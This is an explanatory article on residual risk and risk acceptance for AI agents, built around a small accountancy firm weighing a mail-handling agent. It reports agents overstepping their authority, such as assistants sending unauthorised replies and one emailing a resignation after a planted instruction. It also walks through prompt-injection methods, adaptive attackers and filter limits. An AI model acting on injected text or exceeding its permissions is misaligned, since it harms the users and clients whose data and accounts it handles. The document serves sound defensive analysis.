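# Why no security measure makes an AI agent fully safe: residual risk, risk acceptance and the decision to adopt

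## What residual risk is and what accepting it means

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. A shop with a good lock and an alarm still carries some risk of burglary, and its owner opens for business anyway. The same is true of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (software that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next) to take actions with tools such as email, files, a web browser or a payment system. Every known safeguard leaves some chance that someone will mislead an agent into doing harm, or that it will do harm by mistake. Anyone who adopts an agent is therefore deciding to accept some risk.

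In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, asked developers, users and researchers for advice on securing AI agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about those threats is a barrier to adoption.

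### A small firm considers an agent

Suppose clients, suppliers and the tax office all write to one shared mailbox at a ten-person accountancy firm. Somebody spends much of each day reading the messages, answering the routine ones and filing the attached invoices. The firm is considering an agent that would read the mail, draft and send replies, and file the invoices.

To do that work, the agent needs to see the mailbox, send messages in the firm's name and write to the folders where the firm keeps its records. If the firm withholds any of these permissions, part of the job stays with the staff. But each permission can also be used to do damage. An agent that can send a client her tax return can also send it to a stranger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make it a central point of their joint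 guidance on agents that the access an organisation grants directly determines how much risk the agent can introduce. Their example is a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, mail and contracts, mainly to avoid friction, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

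The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This limits the damage the agent can do but cannot eliminate it as long as the task requires some access.

An agent can do harm because an outsider misleads it or because it errs on its own. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks on models and the behaviour of uncompromised models. It also lists backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has deliberately planted in a model, which count as harm by outsiders. In the firm, an agent erring on its own might file an invoice under the wrong client or give the wrong tax deadline in a reply. It might also take a goal too literally. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time, which might switch off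 security updates because they force a restart. An agent told to empty the firm's mailbox by evening could likewise answer questions that needed an accountant.

The difference between an agent's mistakes and deliberate attacks matters when the firm chooses safeguards. Screening mail from strangers can help against attacks, but it won't stop the agent from getting a deadline wrong. Mistakes are also more or less random, while an attacker looks for the action that would harm the firm most.

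### Prompt injection

Outsiders mislead agents mainly through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent acts for the text's author and not for its user. It works because the model receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's message as one run of text, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it. At the accountancy firm, an email might look like a supplier's query but contain a request for a client's records, written for the agent and perhaps invisible to a person. The sender would need only the firm's email address, with no password or technical access. David C thinks it quite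 possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

He advises designing for the day when an injection succeeds. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, and the firm can work that out before it buys anything. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot send mail as the firm, so an agent reading a stranger's message should not be able to either. The rule is sound, but it also removes a good part of what the firm wanted, which was automatic replies.

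Testers measure how well an agent resists such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker gets the agent to do the harmful thing. The rate depends heavily on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, and David C expects real attackers to need to refine their attacks in this way. He therefore recommends watching for failed actions, which may be an attacker's early attempts.

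### Risk before and after safeguards

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines a threat in its glossary as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's operations. A vulnerability is a condition that allows such an event to occur. For the firm, a fraudster who has its mail address is a threat. The model's failure to keep instructions apart from other text is a vulnerability, and the permission to send mail increases the harm it can cause. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or the damage of a harmful event, such as a spam filter or a rule that a person reads each reply before it goes out.

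Risk here means the likelihood of a loss combined with its severity. Quinn and colleagues multiply the two to get what they call exposure. In an example from NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a $2,000 computer in a reception area has a 75% chance of being stolen, so the exposure is $1,500. Exposure is useful for ranking risks, but it can be the same for a small loss every week and a ruinous one every few decades.

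Quinn and colleagues define inherent risk as the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management" to change its severity. Because an organisation will nearly always have taken some steps already, they mostly work with "current risk". The firm already has some protection too, since its mailbox has a filter and its staff have some sense of what a fraudulent invoice looks like. Inherent risk is still worth estimating, because without it nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

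Residual risk has several official definitions. Quinn and colleagues give NIST's current one: "The risk that remains after risk responses have been documented and performed." NIST's online glossary entry, *residual risk*, also keeps an older version, "Portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied", which covers only security measures and does not require documentation. Under the current definition, a safeguard that the firm has planned but not yet set up does not reduce the residual risk.

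The other standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces it word for word. The vocabulary defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", and its notes add that residual risk can include unidentified risk and that safeguards do not always have the intended or assumed effect. Both points apply to agents, so the firm's residual risk includes the errors it knows about, the ways its safeguards might underperform, and risks it has not identified.

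Risk tolerance is the most residual risk a person or organisation is prepared to accept for a given purpose, so it can vary from one purpose to another. The partners might tolerate the occasional misfiled invoice, which takes someone a few minutes to fix, but have almost no tolerance for a tax return reaching the wrong person.

### Four responses to a risk

Organisations can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. (NIST's guides use "mitigate" for reduce and "transfer" for share.) They can also combine these responses, as in NIST's example of a driver who wears a seat belt and buys insurance.

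The firm would avoid the risk by not adopting the agent, or by leaving out the riskiest part of the job. For example, it could keep the agent away from client mail and let it file only supplier invoices. The six agencies would favour this, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a mailbox full of tax records contains sensitive information. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task could be reduced or eliminated by other means. Here, suppliers could enter their own invoices in a web form.

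Quinn and colleagues want the opportunity lost by avoiding a risk counted as a cost, and in the ISO vocabulary declining an opportunity is itself a source of risk. JJ Milner, whose company builds AI systems and so has an interest in their adoption, told ITWeb that excluding agents does not remove a business's other cyber risks. Staff who open the mail themselves also fall for fraudulent invoices.

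Reducing the risk means adding safeguards. The agent could draft replies for a person to send, and it could file invoices without being able to change a supplier's bank details. Some safeguards create new risks. Quinn and colleagues mention extra login checks that slow staff down. In the firm, the more likely problem is that an employee with dozens of drafts to approve each day will approve some without reading them.

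To share the risk, the firm could buy insurance against a data breach or sign a contract that makes the agent's vendor bear some of the loss. Either would transfer only part of the loss. In NIST's worked example, a company faces a 10% chance of a $1.5 million communications failure and pays $150,000 a year for insurance, which equals the expected loss. Its customers would still be frustrated by a failure. An accountant's clients would likewise be unhappy about a leak, whoever paid for it.

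The firm can accept the risk that remains after these steps, such as the chance that a misleading message leads to a bad draft and a tired colleague sends it. NIST has the person responsible consider acceptance before the other responses, because a risk already within tolerance needs no further spending.

### Accepting a risk and ignoring it

Risk acceptance is an informed decision, by someone entitled to make it, to proceed with a stated residual risk. ISO defines it as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and adds that accepted risks are subject to monitoring and review. Quinn and colleagues' guide has no glossary entry for the term, but its table of responses includes "accept", which covers risks "within risk tolerance levels" and requires no further action except monitoring.

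ISO's wording would let the firm's partners knowingly take a risk larger than they normally would, whereas NIST's calls for one of the other responses when a risk exceeds tolerance. But NIST also concedes that organisations sometimes lack the means to treat such a risk in time, in which case they have implicitly accepted it and, at least for a while, raised their tolerance. NIST's stricter wording seems safer for agents, because a firm that sets its limit only after seeing what the agent does will tend to choose one that allows it.

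Neither version allows a firm to ignore a risk. NIST explicitly excludes this, calling it passive acceptance, and stresses that an accepted risk need not be negligible. If two firms ran the same agent with the same safeguards, but only one had discussed the danger, their residual risk would be identical at first. The firms would differ later, when something went wrong or the vendor changed the product, because only the firm that had discussed the danger would have someone responsible for noticing.

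An acceptance therefore names the risk, its owner and a review date. The accountancy firm might record in a few lines that an outside message could lead the agent to prepare a reply that discloses a client's records, and that the member of staff who checks every reply may miss it. The managing partner would own the risk, and the partners would review it on a fixed date, or sooner if the agent gets new access. In NIST's example of the stolen computer, the owner confirmed that it held no confidential information, added a cable lock, and accepted that theft was still likely. A signed and dated memo records the decision.

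In the ISO vocabulary, the risk owner is the person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. A bookkeeper who connects an agent to the shared mailbox to save time has neither, and has in effect accepted a risk for partners who do not know it exists. NIST attributes many notorious security incidents to people lower in the organisation accepting serious risks without senior leaders knowing. Even a manager's authority to accept risk has limits. A manager may judge that pharmacy records on an unencrypted laptop are a small risk, but that judgement does not settle the matter where the law protects those records. A firm that handles other people's tax affairs should expect similar limits.

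An organisation this small will find it hard to make an informed decision to accept the risk. Ten accountants cannot test an agent against skilled attackers, and no one can list the unidentified part of a residual risk in advance. The firm can rely on a trusted adviser, a person or body whose judgement of a tool the adopter uses in place of a full assessment of their own. Another option is staged adoption, which means starting with limited use and widening it only when set conditions are met. The six agencies recommend something close to this, with access and independence increasing by steps. The firm might let the agent only file invoices until the partners have seen enough of its mistakes to decide whether it should also draft replies.

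## Why no one can prove an agent fully safe

Before the partners of the accountancy firm accept any residual risk, they may well ask the agent's vendor to prove that there is none, which no vendor can do. The usual explanation, that nothing is completely secure, mixes up three claims that need different evidence: that observation can never confirm an agent's safety, that the chance of harm is above zero, and that this chance is large enough to matter. An agent could be perfectly safe without anyone being able to confirm it. It could also have a real chance of doing harm that is smaller than the chance of an office fire, and the partners could accept that without much thought. Theory strongly supports the claim about observation, gives some support to the claim that the chance is above zero, and offers little evidence about how large the chance is.

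### What observation can show

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that no observation can show that something is secure. He treats something as secure if it will avoid bad outcomes. He doesn't define "bad outcome" and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens. If a thief empties a bank account by guessing its password, the password was insecure. Until that happens, the password may be secure, or the theft may still be coming. No number of quiet years can settle the question, because nobody can observe the future. Herley has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record doesn't refute someone who insists that a thief will guess it one day.

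The same asymmetry makes it impossible to refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. Suppose a consultant tells the firm that an agent is insecure unless a second program screens every message it reads. To prove the consultant wrong, someone would have to produce a secure agent without such a screen, but nobody can show that any agent is secure. This is essentially Herley's proof, and it works for any measure, useful or useless. It does not cover the claim that a measure is enough, which a single successful attack can refute.

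Security advice therefore accumulates, because each new attack is a reason to add a measure and no event is a reason to drop one. Passwords are Herley's main example. A separate random password for every account is enough to stop a theft at one site from spreading to others, so experts came to treat it as necessary. Yet a person with 100 accounts, each with a password of modest strength, would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of pi. People can't rank the measures either. In a survey Herley cites, 231 computer security experts differed greatly over which advice to ordinary users was most important. The firm will get a similar list of measures for its agent, and its ten accountants will have no evidence about which ones they can skip.

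Herley proposes making security claims that could turn out false. A useful claim states when a measure should make a visible difference, so that seeing no difference would count against the claim. A time limit also helps, since "this agent will leak a client's records" can never be shown false unless it includes a deadline, such as "by December". Such claims are still hard to test when the harm is rare. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a safeguard helps. Some safeguards also make no difference until others fail, just as lifeboats don't change what happens to passengers until the ship sinks.

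This argument supports only the claim that observation cannot confirm safety. It gives no reason to think that a particular agent will do harm. No observation could refute the claim that "every agent is insecure" either, so anyone who cites Herley as evidence of danger is making the kind of claim he warns against. In his slides on the same argument, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley adds that failing to defend against an attack does not mean succumbing to it. Evidence that the chance of harm is above zero has to come from somewhere else.

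### Proofs and their assumptions

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one, which observation can't do, and computer scientists have proved security properties of real programs. But Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a deduction is certain only about the system its axioms describe. Pythagoras' theorem follows with certainty from Euclid's axioms, but only measurement can show whether physical space fits them. A security proof is certain only about a mathematical model of a program, so somebody still has to find out whether the running program behaves like the model.

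Attackers often succeed by exploiting differences between the model used in a proof and the real system. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code and proved that the system keeps secrets from programs that should not have them. The Spectre attack appeared four years later. It infers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. The proof still held for its model, but the model left out timing. In another of Böhme's cases, researchers identified nine assumptions behind two hardware designs with formal security proofs and showed how to attack the designs through each assumption.

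Böhme gives further reasons why guarantees fail. Developers may not know which properties a system needs until an attacker exploits the lack of one. Android's image editor kept the cropped-out part of a picture in the file, and for about five years nobody at Google treated that as a security flaw. Any guarantee also depends on things its author has to trust, such as the chip and the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. Finally, a system such as a new agent in a small firm may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

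Böhme concludes that people must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. This makes it very plausible that the chance of harm from an agent is above zero, because agents run on large amounts of ordinary software as well as a language model. But his conclusion generalises from many failures, with good explanations for them, and does not prove that any particular system has a flaw. Böhme doesn't dismiss proofs, and he counts seL4 among the most secure systems that exist. He compares security tools to a fishing net that is worth using even though some fish will always slip through.

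Some limits would remain even if the model of a program were perfect. Böhme cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior when run has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He also cites Fred Cohen, who proved in 1987 that no algorithm can detect every computer virus without error. Suppose a detector could correctly classify any program as a virus or harmless. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on itself. If the detector labels it a virus, the program does nothing. If the detector labels it harmless, the program copies itself into other files. Either way the detector is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

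Cohen's result rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector can still catch every virus if it also raises false alarms, as one that flags every program does. The result also does not show how often a good detector would meet a program that defeats it, and it applies only loosely to agents. The firm wants to know whether any message could make its agent do harm. A tester could check any one message by running the agent, since an agent that reads a limited text and takes a limited number of steps will stop. In practice, there are far too many possible messages to try.

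### Instructions and data in one stream

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a more specific argument about language models, which have no boundary between the firm's instructions and a stranger's message. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Developers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. They can't separate instructions from messages this way in a language model, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

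Developers try to separate instructions from data by training models to give priority to instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, marking which text is data, and scanning incoming text for attacks. In David C's view, these methods impose a distinction that language models don't inherently make. Blocking known phrases fails because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Security specialists use "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Specialists can normally fix such a program, but he argues that they cannot fix a language model in the same way. He warns buyers against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

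His argument supports the claim that the chance of harm is above zero for agents built on today's models. He presents this as very likely, not proven, which seems right, because a boundary that nothing enforces may still hold on a given day.

There is a theorem, though, about one common kind of safeguard. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each input before the model reads it. They give every input a score for how harmful the model's response would be, and count the input as safe if the score is below a threshold. They then ask for a wrapper with three properties:

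- it leaves safe inputs unchanged
- it is continuous, meaning that similar inputs produce similar rewrites
- it brings every input below the threshold

They prove that no wrapper has all of them if the inputs form a connected space containing both safe and unsafe points. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

A small example shows why. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own score, and set the threshold at 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Since it is continuous, it must then leave 0.5 unchanged too, and 0.5 is not below the threshold. But a wrapper that changes every number *x* above 0.5 to 1 − *x* makes all of those inputs safe and fails only at 0.5. To show that a whole region of inputs stays unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition, roughly that the harm score rises faster near the boundary than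 the wrapper can bring it down. They found that this condition held in two of the three language models they tested, and that the third had no unsafe region at their threshold.

The theorem shows that a rewriting filter cannot be perfect, but it does not establish whether failures are common. Bhatt and colleagues note that it also does not rule out filters that block an input outright, checks on the model's output, human review, better training or changes to the model itself.

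### Claims that an agent cannot check

Even if engineers managed to separate instructions from data inside a model, the accountancy firm would still receive messages whose claims affect what the agent should do. A message might say that a client has changed bookkeepers and wants her return sent to the new one. Whether the agent should send it depends on whether the claim is true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, build a general argument on cases like this. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. An attacker can lie about any of these to make an action seem appropriate. A rule that accepts all such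 claims will let in the false ones, but rejecting them all would also block the honest ones. An attacker can also argue for the action without lying about these details, for instance by writing that an important client is about to leave, which would make replying helpful to the user if it were true.

They call this argument informal, but they also prove a small theorem that captures its core. It concerns two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In the first, the agent should send the tax return. In the second, an attacker has produced the same message and the agent should not send the return. Because the agent cannot tell the situations apart, it must send the return with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore refuses a legitimate request with probability 1 − *p* in the first situation and makes a harmful mistake with probability *p* in the second. These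 probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. A better model does not help, because the information needed to distinguish the situations is missing.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that every agent faces such a pair of situations, since that depends on what the attacker can imitate and what the agent can check. If an employee phones the client on a number the firm already holds, the ambiguity disappears and the theorem no longer applies. But each kind of check covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new contexts without limit. For the firm, this means the chance of harm is above zero whenever the agent acts on unchecked claims that an outsider could fake, though the theorem does not establish how often outsiders try.

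Their experiments test whether agents and filters cope with this kind of deception. For one dataset they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. In one email the clause claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, and in the other it makes a neutral remark. Two prompt-injection filters could not tell the emails apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The filters were given only the emails, which could not show what the user had authorised, so these scores are less damning than they look.

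The same emails went to an assistant built on the model LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose user had asked only for summaries or similar read-only work. The assistant replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, but also to 49.8% of the neutral ones, so it was mostly overstepping on its own. A version of the model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. As one explanation, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught it to resist the wording of typical attacks and little else.

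A separate test on 150 scenarios used an adaptive attacker, a second language model that revised each email after feedback on how the assistant had responded, for up to fifteen rounds in each of three independent attempts. It got the assistant, then running on Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. When the researchers sent the best revised emails unchanged to assistants built on other companies' models, between 63.3% and 92.6% of the emails worked.

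These figures show how misleading a test with fixed attacks can be, but the 96.7% is not the firm's own chance of harm. The attacker had a copy of the assistant's instructions. Those instructions told the assistant to send messages without asking the user first, so the test left out the safeguard the firm is most likely to use. An attack also counted as successful if the assistant sent an unauthorized message, and many such messages would do little damage.

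Clear limits helped in some of the other experiments. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another, to write to an outsider, that the user had not. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, gpt-5.4 in 34% and claude-sonnet-4-6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for gpt-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

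Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, share the diagnosis but are more hopeful about a remedy. An instruction to delete a file may be tidying that the user asked for or it may be sabotage, and a filter that judges only the wording has to treat both alike. They propose that the system check where the instruction came from, whether it serves the user's goal, and whether the data involved is allowed to go where the action would send it. To do that, the system would need to know which piece of text caused each action. They call the functions that would supply this knowledge "oracles" and concede that perfect versions may not exist. Their proposal would reduce the errors that come from ignoring context, but it would not let the agent verify a statement when the evidence is out of its reach.

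### Designs that isolate outside text

The strongest objection to this pessimism comes from engineers who, instead of trying to make the model resist attacks, limit what outside text can affect, however the model interprets it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the actions to take. The other reads the outside material and has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse an action that breaks a policy, such as sending private data to someone not authorized to see it.

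At the accountancy firm, the user might ask the agent to file the invoices in today's mail. The planning model would write a program that takes each attachment, uses the reading model to extract the supplier and the amount, and files the document by those details. A hidden instruction in an invoice might cause the reading model to give the wrong supplier, and the agent would then misfile the invoice. The instruction could not make the agent email a tax return, because the program has no step that sends email. This guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes, but it covers only the choice of actions. Outside text can still supply false data or influence which of the planned branches the program follows.

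The guarantee costs some usefulness. The planning model has to write its program without seeing the material, and some jobs depend on what the material contains. The size of that cost varies a great deal with the design:

| Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, five models | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without it, on average |
| The same test, two strongest models only | 13.4 points fewer |
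| No protection, 400 tasks in web applications | 55.12% |
| *Secure-CUA* on the same 400 tasks | 53.55% |
| A version of CaMeL on the same 400 tasks | 13.17% |

The first two rows come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of cooperating agents. The rest come from *Secure-CUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a screen as a person would. Its design also commits to actions before reading outside content, but it does so again at every step, so it can adapt as the page changes. It loses less than two points, while the CaMeL version loses about three quarters of the tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports a separation design that brought attacks close to zero and completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent. The loss of usefulness is therefore not inevitable, and an argument against isolation that relies on the worst of these figures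 is out of date.

For some tasks, though, no design helps, because the agent's actions have to depend on outside text. In a web shop, an agent can filter for pink shirts without reading anything a stranger wrote, but it cannot summarise customer reviews without reading them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) sorts tasks on this basis. Its design hides strangers' text from the main agent and lets a separate model answer questions about it only in a fixed form. That is enough when the agent needs a fact in a set format, but not when the user wants the agent to do whatever the text recommends. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that some standard test tasks require decisions based on outside content that no one can verify, and that no agent can complete those tasks with a safety guarantee. In one of its examples, a user tells the agent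 to ask a colleague how to change a setting and then change it, which leaves the user to decide whether to trust the colleague.

A guarantee that holds for one agent can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with CaMeL's protection, and had them summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a member of staff. An instruction hidden in the database reached the last agent inside a request from the agent above it. The last agent treated the whole request as its user's own words and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. No single agent had broken its guarantee, and the fault lay in the hand-over between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average. After the repair, none of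 the attacks in their benchmark succeeded. This fits Böhme's pattern closely, since a sound guarantee for one agent depended on an assumption about who would send it requests.

### Machine-checked proofs for agents

The most rigorous attempt so far to prove something about agents appeared in November 2026. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does not require an agent to reveal nothing, since an assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell strangers when its user is free. Instead, it compares the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never acts on instructions in outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the reference agent could not also leak. It may therefore disclose the user's free dates, which the reference agent also discloses, but not a password reset code,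 which the reference agent never would.

He proves that a simple safeguard meets this standard. As soon as the agent reads anything from an outsider, a monitor outside the model permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could use. If the monitor removed the tools later, an injected instruction could act in between. A proof assistant, software that checks every logical step, verified the theory and its verdicts on 25 example agents in about 31,600 lines.

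The mathematics of this proof is as solid as any in the field, but how it applies to a working agent depends on assumptions that Dongol states openly. The agent must reach its tools only through the monitor, the attacker must not be able to notice when the monitor blocks an action, and displaying a reply to the user must not load an image from the attacker's server. The proof covers leaks of information but not harmful actions that leak nothing, such as deleting files. It also excludes groups of agents, and agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, because these have no fixed plan to compare them with.

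The comparison with a twin can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent's job is to tell a caller whether a guessed PIN is correct. On each call, the twin reveals only whether the guess is right. If an injected instruction makes the real agent reveal the whole PIN, the agent is still relatively secure by the basic definition, because for any two PINs, some guess would have let a caller tell them apart. Dongol acknowledges this and gives a stricter definition for cases where the amount of information revealed matters.

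His safeguard would also stop the accountancy firm's automatic replies, as would the rule about privileges that David C passed on. This loss doesn't affect the proof, because the twin has it too. A monitor that blocks every action would count as relatively secure, and Dongol says that anyone using the method must check separately whether the agent can still do its work. He took the idea of comparing a system with a restrained twin from research on Spectre, the attack that undid seL4's guarantee.

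### How general the impossibility is

Companies that sell agents have largely accepted that they will not eliminate prompt injection. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an agent that operates a web browser for its user, OpenAI wrote that the problem, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI says the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult, but it expects to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do. In one of its own tests, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's statement carries some weight because a company has little to gain from admitting that its product has a permanent weakness, but it also lowers customers' expectations and is a prediction rather than a result.

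In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a July post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection is known to be "impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. He was writing about a new model on which attacks succeeded less often than on its predecessors. Progress in specific cases reduces the chance of harm, but the general impossibility keeps that chance above zero.

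A commenter on the post disputed that the impossibility is general, agreeing that today's models may always be confusable because they take in a single undifferentiated stream of text, but arguing that other architectures seem possible. The objection is fair to part of the case, since David C's argument is about current language models and Bhatt and colleagues explicitly leave room for new designs. Both arguments would be much weaker if engineers built a model that truly kept instructions apart from data. The argument about claims an agent cannot check would still hold, because it depends on what the agent knows and not on how its model works. A human bookkeeper with no telephone would have the same difficulty with the message about the client's new accountant.

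An agent with no access to anything is fully safe but useless, so the claim that no agent can be fully safe is false if taken literally. If the firm's agent can only file invoices, and software outside the model enforces that limit, the agent can still put an invoice in the wrong folder, but no message can make it send a tax return to a stranger, provided that the software works and no other program passes on the agent's output. Each ability the partners add removes one such guarantee, and most of what they want from the agent, above all answering clients, requires the abilities that remove the most important guarantees.

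## What attack tests show, and what a score of zero means

In September 2026, Anthropic published two results for its model Claude Opus 5. In one test, attackers failed in all 1,100 attempts to make an agent running on the model follow planted instructions. In another, attackers succeeded in 91% of 8,000 attempts. The tests behind these attack success rates differed in how the attackers worked, what job the agent had and which safeguards surrounded it. If a vendor quotes a rate to the accountancy firm, the partners need those details to tell whether it applies to their mailbox.

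Laboratories publish most of these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the laboratory tested it.

### How testers build an attack test

A tester stages a scenario in which the agent has a task, some tools and some material to read, part of which contains planted text. One of Anthropic's examples would suit the accountancy firm. A user asks the agent to summarise an inbox, and one email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outsider. The tester decides in advance what counts as harm, and often a program checks whether it happened.

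An attempt is one run of a scenario. Testers usually allow many attempts per scenario and then calculate two success rates. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

The per-attempt and per-scenario success rates can rank models in opposite orders. In one of Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. Two attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower per-attempt rate (0.07% against 0.18%), but Opus 5 had the lower per-scenario rate (one of 14 against two). Anthropic attributes the per-attempt difference to noise, which is reasonable with so few successes.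 In larger tests, the per-attempt rate indicates how hard an attacker has to work, and the per-scenario rate indicates how many jobs have a weakness that a patient attacker can find.

The attacker affects a test's score even more than the counting does. Some tests replay a fixed set of attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to mislead AI agents, and it builds a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from attacks that worked on several models. The September 2026 version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, with harms that include leaked data, deleted data and unintended payments. Fixed tests make models easy to compare but become less useful over time. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

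Other tests use an adaptive attacker, such as Gray Swan's program Shade, which learns from its own attempts which attacks work. In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade against older Claude models on the same scenarios used in the test, then runs it unchanged against the new model, so it doesn't adjust to the model being tested.

Testers also choose which safeguards to leave on. Anthropic has probes that inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In some products it adds a second program that checks the agent's intended actions and blocks dangerous ones, and it calls the combination auto mode. A test with these safeguards on measures Anthropic's product. If another company builds a mail agent on the same model, only results from tests of the model without the safeguards carry over to it.

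Even minor settings can change a score. Claude models can reason in writing before they act, which Anthropic calls thinking. In its September card, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier runs, which had thinking on when it was supposed to be off. In July, Anthropic had published a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking in the screen-operating test. The corrected figure was 3.57%, about nine times as high, although an older model answered some of the requests in the September runs.

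### Results from 2026

On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1 remained vulnerable mostly when operating a screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, where the agent calls its tools directly instead of clicking through windows. The accountancy firm could ask its vendor how the agent would reach the mailbox, because that determines which figure is relevant.

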